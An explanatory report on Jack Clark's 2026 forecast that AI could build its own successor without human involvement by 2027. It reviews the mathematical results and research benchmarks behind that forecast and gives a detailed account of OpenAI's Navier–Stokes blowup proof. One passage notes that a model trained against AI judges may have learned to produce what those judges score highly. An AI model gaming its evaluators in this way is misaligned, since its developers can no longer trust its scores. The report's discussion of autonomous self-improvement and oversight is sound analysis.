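# The AI mathematics breakthroughs Jack Clark called creative in October 2026, and his case that self-improving AI is near

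## What Clark said in October 2026 and which results he named

During 2026, AI systems answered several mathematical questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI had made "creative-seeming math breakthroughs". He also cited results from TasteVal, a new test of how well AI systems design and interpret machine-learning experiments. Together, the breakthroughs and the test results led him to expect that AI would more likely become able to build its own successor in 2027 than in 2028. Five days later, in a lecture in Bangkok, he named some of the mathematical results, which concerned the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and several problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

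Whether Clark's conclusion follows depends on how much the mathematical results needed new ideas, how much of a researcher's skill TasteVal measures, and whether an ability shown in mathematics carries over to building AI.

Clark studied English literature and creative writing, then covered data centres and supercomputers for the British technology site The Register before moving to Bloomberg in 2014, according to a profile by the Chinese outlet 字母榜, *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026). In 2016 he left journalism for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a few years later he co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In October 2026 he was Anthropic's head of public benefit, as the Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported in *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026).

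Clark also writes Import AI, a newsletter on AI research. A typical issue summarises a handful of recent papers and company posts, each followed by a few sentences of his own under the words "Why this matters". Most issues also include a short science fiction story. His October forecast appeared in one of the "Why this matters" passages, which helps explain why it is so brief.

### The terms

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has answered. Many open problems are conjectures, which are statements that someone has proposed as true but not proved. A mathematician can settle a conjecture by proving it, which means showing through logical steps from accepted facts that it holds in every case, or by finding a counterexample, a single case in which it fails.

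The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. That one counterexample disproves the claim that the formula gives a prime for every whole number from 0 upward, which the forty successes before it could not prove. Counterexamples can also be easier to check than proofs. Anyone can multiply 41 by 41, but experts may need months to check a long proof, and any line of it could contain a mistake.

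Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step, takes over much of that reading. In *Import AI 480*, Clark describes a case from later in the autumn. The startup Physical Superintelligence set a research system, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, to work on a 2008 conjecture about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof passed Lean's check. Passing shows that the reasoning is valid, but people still have to make sure that the statement in Lean matches the question they meant to ask, and they may still have to work out why the proof succeeds.

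Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means AI systems designing and training their own more capable successors. In *Is AI Really Taking All the Jobs?*, an interview with Clark for the magazine Reason, Gillespie (2026) described the fully developed form, which Clark calls "full RSI", as AI's ability to build itself without human input. Partial forms already exist. The Chinese developer Zhipu used its GLM-5.3 model to speed up the software that runs a cheaper sister model. As Clark recounts it, an AI agent analysed the system, formed hypotheses and changed the code until the software handled three times as much work. Zhipu's engineers set the agent's objectives and limits, which no human would do in full RSI.

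### The newsletter of 12 October

Clark (2026) made the forecast in *Import AI 476*, at the end of an item on TasteVal, a test from P-Zero Research. P-Zero reported that the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had beaten a baseline set by human experts. Clark summarised the test, then discussed what it meant for RSI.

Clark began by returning to an essay from earlier in the year, *AI Systems Are About To Start Building Themselves*. In it he had treated creativity as a key variable in how fast AI could become able to improve itself. He had judged that AI systems had not yet shown creativity "in a transformative and major way", though he thought some results in mathematics were suggestive of it. Since then, he wrote in October, AI systems had become tremendously better at making creative-seeming breakthroughs in mathematics, and benchmarks such as TasteVal gave some signs that they were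 becoming good at AI research too.

Clark made a stronger claim about the mathematics than about AI research. He used the word "tremendous" for the mathematics, but described the evidence about AI research only as "some signs". He also hedged the claim about mathematics by calling the results "creative-seeming", which describes how they look to an observer and leaves open what produced them.

Clark wrote that he now thought it "more likely we'll see full RSI become possible in 2027"; he had previously thought 2028 more likely.

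Clark attached no percentage to the new date. In May he had put the chance of AI training its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent, and in October he did not say whether that figure had changed. He was also ranking one year against another, so his statement would be consistent with, for example, a 35 percent chance for 2027 and a 25 percent chance for 2028.

Expecting full RSI to become possible in 2027 is a weaker claim than expecting it to happen that year. A company could have a system able to train its successor unaided and still keep people in charge of the work, out of caution or because a law required it. Clark said in Bangkok that laboratories like Anthropic would have to decide how much oversight to apply to AI-driven research, and that rules would probably be needed too.

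Clark's move to 2027 was less sudden than it sounds. Seven issues earlier, in Import AI 469, he had discussed a set of games whose rules the player must discover by experiment. He guessed that AI would match people at them by the middle of 2027, and that RSI should then "seriously kick off". In October he stated this expectation more generally, without tying it to one test.

Clark named no mathematical result in the passage. Someone who read only that issue would learn that he found the breakthroughs impressive but could not judge whether he was right.

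### The lecture in Bangkok

Clark named the results on 17 October, when he gave the Per Jacobsson lecture to several hundred government and finance officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. He published the text two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He introduced it as the product of a trend he had covered all year, in which AI had begun to work at the frontier of human science, "sometimes autonomously".

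The lecture's thesis was that the singularity had begun. By this he meant a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep pace. As evidence he offered examples from biology, where researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and from robotics, where AI systems were increasingly able to operate laboratory equipment at a distance. Mathematics came first, with these examples:

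- The Navier–Stokes problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that one of its internal, unreleased models had solved it, as Klainerman (2026) recounts in *AI will not make mathematicians obsolete*.
- The Jacobian conjecture is a claim about when a transformation built from polynomials can be undone by another of the same kind. It appears on a list of problems for the twenty-first century that the American mathematician Stephen Smale drew up in 1998.
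- The Erdős problems are the many hundreds of questions that Erdős, who died in 1996, left in his papers and talks. They range from minor puzzles to major problems. Clark spoke of "several" and did not say which.

Clark first said only that people had used AI systems "to propose solutions" to these problems. He then went further, saying that in many cases the systems had been responsible for core insights that made the solution possible. The argument about creativity depends on this second claim, because a machine could also contribute to a solution by carrying out long calculations that a person had planned. Clark did not claim this for every problem, or say which insights came from a machine and which from a mathematician.

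Clark very likely had these breakthroughs in mind on 12 October, though this is an inference. The two texts are five days apart and discuss the same year's mathematics. In the lecture, he also connected that mathematics with creativity, saying that AI's advances were "sufficiently creative" that people were now spending time trying to decode them. Two of the three items had already appeared in his newsletter. In *Import AI 473*, Clark included the Navier–Stokes solution in a short story about a "cascade" of machine discoveries in 2026. Three issues earlier, he had summarised a research note by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which listed the Jacobian conjecture among the well-known problems recently solved.

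The list may not be complete. Clark introduced it with the word "like", which suggests he was giving examples, and he knew of other results. During the summer, OpenAI had reported using an early version of its Astra model to solve ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, in fields from high-dimensional geometry to group theory. Clark covered them at length in *Import AI 467* and placed them in "the creativity ballpark", though he noted that one could also read them as very hard problems whose direction people had already chosen. Those ten may well have been among the breakthroughs he meant. The Bangkok list is still the best guide to his thinking, since it contains the results he picked when he had to persuade people from outside the field.

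### The other evidence in the lecture

Clark also cited scores from three tests. One, FrontierMath, was released in November 2024 and consists of hundreds of hard problems selected by professional mathematicians. The best AI systems solved 2 percent of them at the start and 94 percent by October 2026. Another, Humanity's Last Exam, covers subjects from chemistry to classical literature. The top score was about 8 percent when the exam appeared in January 2025, and by the week of the lecture Claude Opus 5.5 had raised it to 67.7 percent.

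These scores rose steeply, but they measure something different from the results on Clark's list. The people who wrote the questions already had the answers, whereas an open problem has no known answer to check against. A high score therefore shows command of difficult material, but a system could earn it without discovering anything new to mathematicians.

The third test, TheoPhysEval, was closer to the limits of current knowledge. It contains 50 theoretical physics problems from physicists around the world, all unpublished, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra initially scored in the high 80s (percent). According to the physicist Suvrat Raju, whom Clark quoted, when the organisers looked into the apparent mistakes, the models' output, especially Astra's, kept contradicting the experts' answers. In several cases the experts rechecked their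 calculations and found subtle errors deep in them. After the corrections, Astra had 49 of the 50 right. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026), gave the same figure from the physicists' paper.

Rechecking only the answers a model seemed to get wrong can raise its score but not lower it, because nobody looks for answers that were marked correct through luck or because the expert had made the same mistake. The last few points of the score are therefore less reliable. The corrections are harder to dismiss, because the experts confirmed them against their own work. Raju also said he knew of no individual who could solve any significant fraction of the problems without AI. Still, each problem came from a physicist who already had a solution, and finding an error in someone's calculation is a different achievement from thinking of a new approach.

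Clark told his audience that the results mattered to him because work that extends the frontier of knowledge implicitly tests creativity, which he called one of the last frontiers of AI capability. If AI systems could solve scientific problems creatively, he expected that ability to generalise to many other domains, which he said certainly included AI research. The forecast in the newsletter also assumes that creative success in one field leads to capability in another.

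### Clark's interest in the matter

Clark has a financial interest in people believing that AI will soon be able to build better AI, because that belief helps the valuation of Anthropic, which he co-founded. Anthropic's model leads TasteVal, and Clark quoted its result in the newsletter item without saying who makes it, though regular readers would have known. 财联社 noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, with a listing expected in November and a valuation that press reports put at around 1.5 trillion dollars. In September, Forbes had estimated Clark's own fortune at 15.5 billion dollars, according to 字母榜.

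Clark was open about part of this. In his introduction to the printed lecture, he called himself both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people making it happen, and he wrote that he was trying to be clear about his own culpability. In the lecture, he also asked governments for "unusual and serious rules" for companies like his. His choice of examples also counts in his favour, because the most famous result on his list, Navier–Stokes, and the model that scored 49 out of 50 in physics both came from OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. The mathematics depends least on his word of any part of his argument, because other people can check the proofs.

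## Why creativity mattered to Clark's forecast

Clark's October forecast revised one he had published on 4 May in *Import AI 455*. Clark (2026) estimated at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, would be able to train its own successor with no human involved. He wrote that he would say 30 percent for 2027 if pushed, and he did not expect it to happen in 2026.

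Clark's May forecast implied a chance of about 30 percent for 2028 itself, almost the same as for 2027, so a change of a few points was enough to put 2027 ahead in October. The other 40 percent covered later dates and the possibility that no AI would ever train its own successor. If none had done so by the end of 2028, he thought, that would expose a fundamental deficiency in the current way of building AI, and people would have to invent something new.

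Clark also thought a smaller model might train its successor within a year or two, as a proof of concept. This would be harder with frontier models, which cost far more and depend on many people working extremely hard.

### What the benchmarks covered

Clark based the forecast on public test results and asked readers to judge them together because any single benchmark has flaws. In SWE-Bench, an AI system has to resolve real problems that developers reported in open-source software. The best score rose from about 2 percent in late 2023 to 93.9 percent in the spring of 2026. METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. It grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. CORE-Bench requires a system to rerun the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the results.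 Scores rose from 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025, when one of the benchmark's creators declared it solved. In PostTrainBench, a system has to train a small open model further to improve its scores on tests in areas such as mathematics or coding. The best systems scored between 25 and 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for the versions that professional developers had trained.

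Clark concluded from these results that AI could automate much, and perhaps all, of AI engineering. He said it was not yet clear how much of AI research it could automate.

In all four tests, people choose the task and decide what counts as success, so a system can score full marks without deciding which problem is worth working on. PostTrainBench comes closest to research because the system picks its own training method. It was also the test on which AI was furthest behind.

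### Engineering and new ideas

Clark asked whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego. Einstein's theory replaced the accepted account of gravity, while anyone patient enough can finish a Lego model brick by brick. In May, Clark thought that AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas" but might not need to.

Clark gave the transformer and mixture-of-experts as examples of radical ideas in AI. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is a neural network design that lets a model weigh each word in a passage against the others. In a mixture-of-experts design, only part of the network works on each piece of text, so a large model costs less to run. Ideas like these make AI much more efficient, but Clark thought they were rare. In his account, researchers mostly take a system that works, enlarge some part of it, such as the data or the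 computing power, fix what breaks, and enlarge it again. Much of the rest of their work is rerunning existing experiments with different settings. Intuition helps researchers choose the settings, but software can search through them too, and engineers had long ago automated an early form of this search for neural network design.

Clark based his estimate of how much progress comes from radical ideas and how much from steady engineering on his reading of the field and on Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1 percent inspiration and 99 percent perspiration. He offered no measurement. Rare ideas can still account for a large share of progress. The language models in Clark's benchmarks all derive from the transformer, which means much of the steady engineering he describes has built on one radical idea.

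If Clark is right about the balance, even a fairly uncreative AI could improve itself, though more slowly than one with new ideas. Yet he implied that progress depends on creativity when he explained why he did not expect a self-trained successor in 2027, writing that AI research contains "some requirement for creativity and heterodox insights".

Both could be true at different times. An AI system could build its successor without a new idea by following its developer's existing method, training a larger model and fixing whatever goes wrong. But if the larger model were hardly any better, someone would have to work out why and think of another approach, and an uncreative system might be stuck.

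Signs of creativity in the mathematics of 2026 might bring the forecast date forward by some months if creativity mainly affects how fast AI becomes able to build a better successor. They matter more if AI cannot build one without creativity, because then its arrival removes the last big obstacle. Clark's wording in October fits the more modest reading, since he tied creativity to how fast AI reaches that point.

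### The mathematics Clark had in May

The essay mentioned two mathematical results that Clark thought suggestive. In one, a team of mathematicians used a system running on Google's Gemini model to attempt about 700 Erdős problems. They got 13 solutions and considered one of them interesting, the solution to problem 1051. They tentatively described even that one as an early example of AI autonomously resolving a "slightly non-trivial" open problem of mild wider interest.

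The other result was a proof by researchers at Stanford, Google DeepMind and two universities in Canada and Australia. They said Gemini and related tools had given "very substantial input" to its discovery. Clark called such partnerships between people and machines "centaurs" and noted that most of AI's contributions to science so far had come from them.

Clark wrote that one could see creative intuition in these results "if you squint", but he also gave two reasons for doubt. The first was that mathematics and computer science might be unusually well suited to AI, in which case success there would be little evidence of what AI could do in other fields. The second was that people still cited Move 37 as the standard example of machine insight, ten years after DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts had found that move both strange and brilliant,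 and Clark took the lack of a more impressive successor as a weakly discouraging sign.

The results Clark named in Bangkok largely address the complaint about Move 37. But because they are all in mathematics, they can't show whether mathematics is a special case.

### How Clark's view moved over the summer

Clark's dates hardly changed at first. In a lecture he gave at Oxford and printed in *Import AI 458*, he said that an AI able to develop its own successor could arrive "within the next two years, and possibly sooner". In a list of dated predictions, he put it in December 2028. The same list had a team of humans and an AI making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize 20 months earlier, in April 2027.

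Two issues later Clark repeated the 60 percent figure and distinguished full RSI from a "more prosaic" kind, in which AI makes the staff of an AI company steadily more productive. He thought the prosaic kind had begun at Anthropic, where staff were merging eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2024. That figure doesn't measure new ideas. Soon afterwards, in Import AI 462, he wrote that AI did not yet show the "paradigm-changing creativity" that seemed necessary for large advances. He thought systems without it might still produce slightly better versions of themselves.

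In Import AI 467, Clark reported evidence on both sides. The discouraging evidence came from a "shadow evaluation", in which researchers from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations tested whether AI could do original machine learning research. They took two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not yet public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with ample resources, and asked the paper's human authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives inputs that no longer resemble its training data.

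The authors rejected both of the agent's papers, one with a score of 2 ("reject") and the other with a 1 ("strong reject"). They complained of poorly motivated experiments, impenetrable prose and the lack of a novel contribution. The agent had solved the engineering problems, but it settled on a few lines of research very early, failed to act on feedback about its experimental design and struggled to abandon approaches that weren't working. Clark called this a somewhat bearish signal for recursive self-improvement arriving early. It reminded him of an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents made good progress on a safety problem only after a human researcher had given them promising directions.

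Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. Still, the agent's failure was specific. It could not change course, and the May benchmarks did not test that ability.

The same issue of the newsletter covered OpenAI's ten solved problems, so AI looked creative in mathematics and formulaic in AI research. This may be partly because OpenAI's Astra was newer than Opus 4.8. The difference between the fields may also have contributed. Mathematicians had stated the ten problems precisely, and Clark pointed out that solutions in mathematics are easy to verify, whereas the agent in the shadow evaluation had to decide for itself which experiments would make a convincing case. Clark added that it remained to be seen whether AI could come up with its own questions.

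Meanwhile, the engineering side of his case grew stronger. In Import AI 468, Clark reported that the startup Intology had raised the best PostTrainBench score to 44.7 percent by running Claude Opus 5 inside software that organises the model's work. The same model scored 34.1 percent on its own. In a variant without the usual limit of ten hours on one chip, Intology's system used more than 4,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and reached 51.6 percent, just above the human baseline. Clark guessed that AI would pass the human score on the standard test before the end of 2026.

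### DiG-bench

One issue later, in *Import AI 469*, Clark described a test that came closer to measuring the missing ability. DiG-bench, short for Discovery in Games, is by researchers from Oxford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere, and consists of 70 text-based games that experts made by hand. The player starts without knowing the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting and watching what changes. If a symbol disappears after a move, for instance, the cause might be the move itself, the position of another symbol or the number of turns so far, and the player has to find a way to tell these apart.

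The games offer between 2 and 34 actions at each step, and most have several levels. The designers sorted them into seven tiers of difficulty. They also included an optional mode that allows players more steps to experiment. They released 21 games and kept the other 49 private so AI developers could not train on them.

| Tier | AI systems that beat at least some games or levels |
|---|---|
| 7 (hardest) | Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with a success rate of about 20 percent |
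| 6 | Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, when working through an agent program such as Claude Code |
| 4 | GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Clark compared the 20 percent in the top tier with the 100 percent that individual people had managed, which is a demanding standard. At least one person has beaten every game, but players found many of the games difficult, so a typical player might also score well below 100 percent.

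Clark treated DiG-bench as a measure of a prerequisite for creativity. That description is careful, because finding a rule that a game designer has hidden is different from having an idea that nobody has had. But DiG-bench resembles experimental science more closely than a proof does, because the player has to choose what to try next and give up wrong guesses. The agent in the shadow evaluation was bad at both. Clark made his guess about these games and mid-2027 before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result.

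In the same issue he saw early signs of research taste in Faraday, a small model from the startup Inherent that directs a larger coding agent. Inherent took 100 scientific papers, removed individual results and trained Faraday to run experiments to fill the gaps. Faraday did better than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73 percent of the machine-learning tasks, and on 60 percent of tasks from other sciences that it had not trained on. AI judges both decided these comparisons and supplied the rewards in training, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce what such judges score highly. The tasks also had known answers, and the results are evidence of skill in designing an experiment to answer someone else's question.

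In the next issue, Clark reported contrary evidence from METR, which had looked for signs that AI was speeding up discovery. It found a major acceleration in finding software vulnerabilities, a minor one in mathematics and no measurable one in seven optimisation problems that it used to track progress in AI research and related computing. AI had contributed to two of the seven, both about training small models quickly. Clark suspected that progress speeds up when models go through a sudden change "for a given skill", as they had with coding in 2025 and cybersecurity in 2026. He said the key question was whether such changes would happen in other parts of science.

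### The argument in October

Clark never set out his October reasoning step by step. Put together from the newsletter of 12 October and the Bangkok lecture, it runs as follows:

1. Doing science at the frontier requires creativity.
2. AI systems have now done frontier mathematics.
3. Creativity carries over from one field to another, including to AI research.
4. TasteVal, which tests research skill directly, shows that skill rising.
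5. The ingredient that was missing in May is therefore arriving, and full RSI is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028.

The argument also rests on the assumption that creativity was the main thing missing. The May benchmarks and the newer PostTrainBench scores are relevant because they support the claim that AI can do most of the engineering.

The claim that AI has done frontier mathematics has the firmest support, but it is less certain that the work required creativity. In May Clark had written that when AI beat people at hard scientific tasks, it was difficult to tell inventiveness from "mastery of rote learning". Over the summer he still allowed two interpretations of OpenAI's ten results, but in Bangkok he gave only the creative one. The results had become more impressive by then, but a system can also solve a famous problem by trying known methods faster and for longer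 than any person could. The only way to tell which happened is to examine the proofs.

TasteVal is independent evidence because P-Zero Research collected it and Clark only reported it. Clark explained in *Import AI 476* that P-Zero counts three abilities as research taste: picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The problem is fixed in advance, so TasteVal measures only the last two. The mathematics results don't show that AI can pick problems either, because people had posed the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and the Erdős problems long before any AI worked on them. Clark's summer question, whether AI can find its own questions, was therefore still open in October. That question may matter less for AI research than for mathematics, if he is right that most progress in AI comes from pursuing obvious goals such as making a model larger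 or cheaper.

Clark gave no direct evidence for his claim that creativity carries over to AI research, which he introduced in the lecture with "My view is". The closest he came was to observe that a single frontier model can now do advanced work in several sciences. That shows breadth, but a model might have learned each science separately from that science's own literature. After the METR study, he suggested that sudden improvements come one skill at a time, which fits separate learning at least as well as it fits creativity carrying over.

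TasteVal therefore matters more to the forecast than the short passage about it suggests. If it measures research skill well, Clark has direct evidence about AI research and hardly needs to infer anything from mathematics. Otherwise, the forecast depends on mathematics, which he warned in May might be an exception.

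## The Navier–Stokes problem

The most famous result on Clark's list is that, according to the Navier–Stokes equations, a smoothly flowing fluid can reach infinite speed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof, found by a large group of AI agents, for a fluid with an outside force acting on it. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a separate proof for a fluid with no outside force, which they had made heavy use of AI to produce. Clark gave his lecture between the two dates, so he was referring to OpenAI's proof.

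### The equations

For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with its density set to one, the equations are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity, which has a speed and direction at every point and moment. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, with the acceleration on the left and the forces on the right.

The acceleration has two parts. The term ∂u/∂t is the change in velocity at a fixed point. The advection term, (u·∇)u, is the change in a parcel's velocity as it moves to where the flow is different. When a steady river enters a narrow gorge, the speed at each point does not change over time, but every parcel of water speeds up as it moves into the gorge.

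On the right, −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low pressure. The term ν∆u is viscosity, or internal friction, which pulls the velocity at each point towards the average of its surroundings. The number ν is large for honey and small for water. The last term, f, is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means that as much fluid flows into any region as flows out.

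*Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) traces the main difficulty to the advection term, in which the velocity affects its own evolution. A fast, uneven flow can therefore make itself faster and more uneven. Viscosity smooths out differences in velocity, and the problem is whether this smoothing is always strong enough to counteract the effect of advection.

If it does not, the flow can develop a singularity, also called a blowup, in which the fluid's highest speed grows without limit as some finite moment approaches. Jean Leray ruled this out for two-dimensional flow in an unbounded plane, and Olga Ladyzhenskaya did so for bounded regions, according to *Instantaneous Type I blow-up and non-uniqueness of smooth solutions* (2025), which still listed the three-dimensional question as open in November 2025. Real water is made of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast, so the equations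 would stop describing it at a singularity.

### The four official statements

Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem. It contains four statements, and proving any one of them counts as a solution.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
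| B | Periodic box | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| C | Unbounded | Any suitable smooth force | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever |
| D | Periodic box | Any suitable smooth force | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts forever |

A periodic box is a cube in which fluid that leaves through one face comes back in through the opposite one. In C and D, the starting flow and the force must also meet conditions that keep them well behaved far away and at late times. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) summarises the conditions for C as a smooth starting flow and force that both decay.

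A and C could both have been true, if a fluid left to itself always stayed smooth but a carefully chosen force could drive it to a singularity. A blowup without any force would disprove A and also prove C, because zero is a permitted force. A blowup that needs a force proves C but leaves A open.

The force f makes a blowup easier to construct because a mathematician can choose the flow first. Any incompressible flow satisfies the equation if f is defined as the difference between the two sides when f is left out. Without a force, that difference has to be zero everywhere.

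The force must be smooth, so it and all its rates of change have to stay finite, even at the moment of the singularity. This rules out creating a singularity by pushing the fluid infinitely hard. A finite force acting for a finite time cannot produce infinite speed by itself, so the fluid's own pressure and motion have to provide most of the acceleration.

### Where earlier attempts had stuck

In 1934 Leray proved that the three-dimensional equations always have solutions in a generalised sense, but he could not show that they stay smooth. Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg later showed that any singularities must be very sparse in space and time, but did not rule out isolated ones. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, then constructed a blowup for an altered equation, in which he replaced the advection term with an averaged version that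 conserves energy in the same way. His result showed that conservation of energy alone is not enough to prove smoothness.

Many specialists looking for a blowup started with the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. "The natural path to Navier-Stokes would be to go through Euler", Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told Scientific American in June 2026. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo had used computer simulations to find a likely blowup of the Euler equations in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. A later proof used computers to keep track of every possible numerical error. But the official problem has no wall, unlike the cylinder. Fefferman said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) that with a wall, the singularity may come from the fluid's interaction with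 it, whereas without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff".

Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa took another approach, which did not depend on computers. They built a flow from an infinite series of layers, each finer than the last. Tao (2026) explained in a Mastodon thread that the existing flow amplifies a small, localised wave exponentially until the wave takes over, just in time to amplify a still finer one. The fine waves have little effect on the larger flow.

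By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a singularity in a version of the Euler equations, but the force it needed was not smooth. This force was an infinite sum of smooth forces, one for each layer, and such a sum can be rough. For example, suppose the nth ripple in a series has height 1/2ⁿ and wavelength 1/4ⁿ. The heights add up to a finite total, but the steepness of the nth ripple is about 2ⁿ, so the slopes grow without limit. The pair had also worked with Fan Zheng on a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, and again the force was rough.

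Alpöge and Buckmaster removed this obstacle for the Euler equations in August 2026, with a lot of help from language models, including OpenAI's. Progress had been slow for most of the year. Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", but it had passed the check in Lean by 22 August. They announced the Euler result late on 7 September, along with smooth-force blowups for two related systems. For Navier–Stokes, they had only an unverified proof for an easier version of the equations. OpenAI made its announcement about 12 hours later.

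### How OpenAI's proof works

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves statements C and D. For every positive viscosity, it constructs a smooth force that acts only in a bounded region and for a limited time. The fluid starts at rest and reaches a singularity at time 1, while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. Because the whole flow stays in a bounded region, it also fits inside a periodic box, which proves D.

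The construction begins with a vortex. Fluid spirals in towards a vertical axis and leaves upwards and downwards along it. The fluid spins faster as it moves inwards, for the same reason a skater does when pulling in their arms. Viscosity carries some of the spin back out, but the inflow replaces what is lost, and the outflow along the axis makes room for more fluid.

Let τ be the time left until the singularity, and let h be a fixed number between 0 and 0.01. The core's radius shrinks in proportion to √τ and its height in proportion to √τ/τ^h, while its speed grows in proportion to 1/(√τ·τ^h). If h is 0.005 and τ is one millionth, then, ignoring constant factors, the radius is about a thousandth and the speed is a little over 1,000. The core's energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed, which is about a thousandth. As τ approaches zero, the speed becomes infinite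 but the energy shrinks towards zero, because the volume shrinks faster than the square of the speed grows.

OpenAI compares the stretched vortex to spaghetti, but with such a small h the stretching is extremely slow. For the core to become ten times more slender, the remaining time must shrink by a factor of more than 10^100. The small h still matters to the proof because it makes the rotation gradually outpace the effect of viscosity across the core. It also makes viscosity along the axis gradually less important, so the proof can treat that viscosity as a series of ever-smaller corrections.

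The difficulty comes where the vortex meets calmer fluid. Far from the axis, the fluid simply circles, more slowly with distance, and satisfies the equations exactly. The core satisfies them to a good approximation. But some momentum is missing in the ring-shaped region between them. An outside force could supply it, but that force would become infinite at the singularity.

The proof therefore adds small oscillating pulses in this ring, so that the fluid's own motion carries the missing momentum. Suppose one parcel of fluid moves outwards at speed 1 with 1 unit of extra rotation, while a neighbouring parcel moves inwards at speed 1 with 1 unit too little. Their velocities average to zero, but both transfer rotation outwards, because the first takes extra rotation out and the second brings too little in. Through the advection term, this average transfer acts on the vortex like a force. The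 proof sets the strength of the pulses so that this force cancels the infinite part of the leftover.

An exponentially small outside force is enough to start each pulse. The pulse then grows exponentially by drawing energy from the vortex, where neighbouring rings of fluid move at different speeds. This difference in speed also keeps shortening the pulse's wavelength, which strengthens the effect of viscosity until the pulse dies away. Because the pulse is tiny when it starts and ends, switching it on and off in the proof adds very little error.

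The proof needs two kinds of pulse because momentum is missing both around the axis and along it. Each kind moves the two sorts of momentum in a fixed ratio, and its strength cannot be negative, so the two together can supply only some combinations. The proof adds a fine ripple to the vortex's velocity profile so that the vortex needs one of these combinations. Dividing a ripple's height by a hundred and multiplying its number of waves by a hundred leaves its slope the same, so the ripple can change how quickly velocity varies with radius while hardly changing the velocity itself. The vortex must also be slightly lopsided, because the pulses near the middle would not grow enough if its upper and lower halves were mirror images.

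The pulses introduce new errors. The proof corrects them in repeated cycles, and with each cycle the remaining error vanishes faster as the singularity approaches. The exponent for this rate starts at 1/5 and rises by 1/10 per cycle. Because the cycles can continue forever, the final error vanishes faster than any power of the distance to the singularity. This final error is the outside force, and it stays smooth to the end.

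The last step is to show that no other flow could avoid the singularity. Any smooth flow with bounded energy, the same force and the same starting state would have to match the constructed flow at every moment before time 1. Its speed would then become infinite too, so it could not be smooth.

### What was new in it

The manuscript credits many of its parts to earlier work. Alexander Lifschitz and Eliezer Hameiri, and separately Susan Friedlander and Misha Vishik, worked out how short waves evolve as a larger flow carries them. Paul Billant and François Gallaire found a general condition for this kind of instability in rotating fluids. Sara Daneri and László Székelyhidi used oscillations to produce a required transfer of momentum in the Euler equations. The new idea seems to be combining these parts in a collapsing vortex whose own instability produces the pulses it needs to keep collapsing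 without an infinite force.

Quanta Magazine reported that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Fefferman called the two the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Quanta's account clearly fits Alpöge and Buckmaster, who set out to complete the Spanish programme, but it fits OpenAI's proof less well. The historical section of OpenAI's manuscript does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, and the proof's mechanism is different. In Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's cascade, the fine waves barely affect the larger flow, whereas OpenAI's proof depends on the pulses acting back on the vortex.

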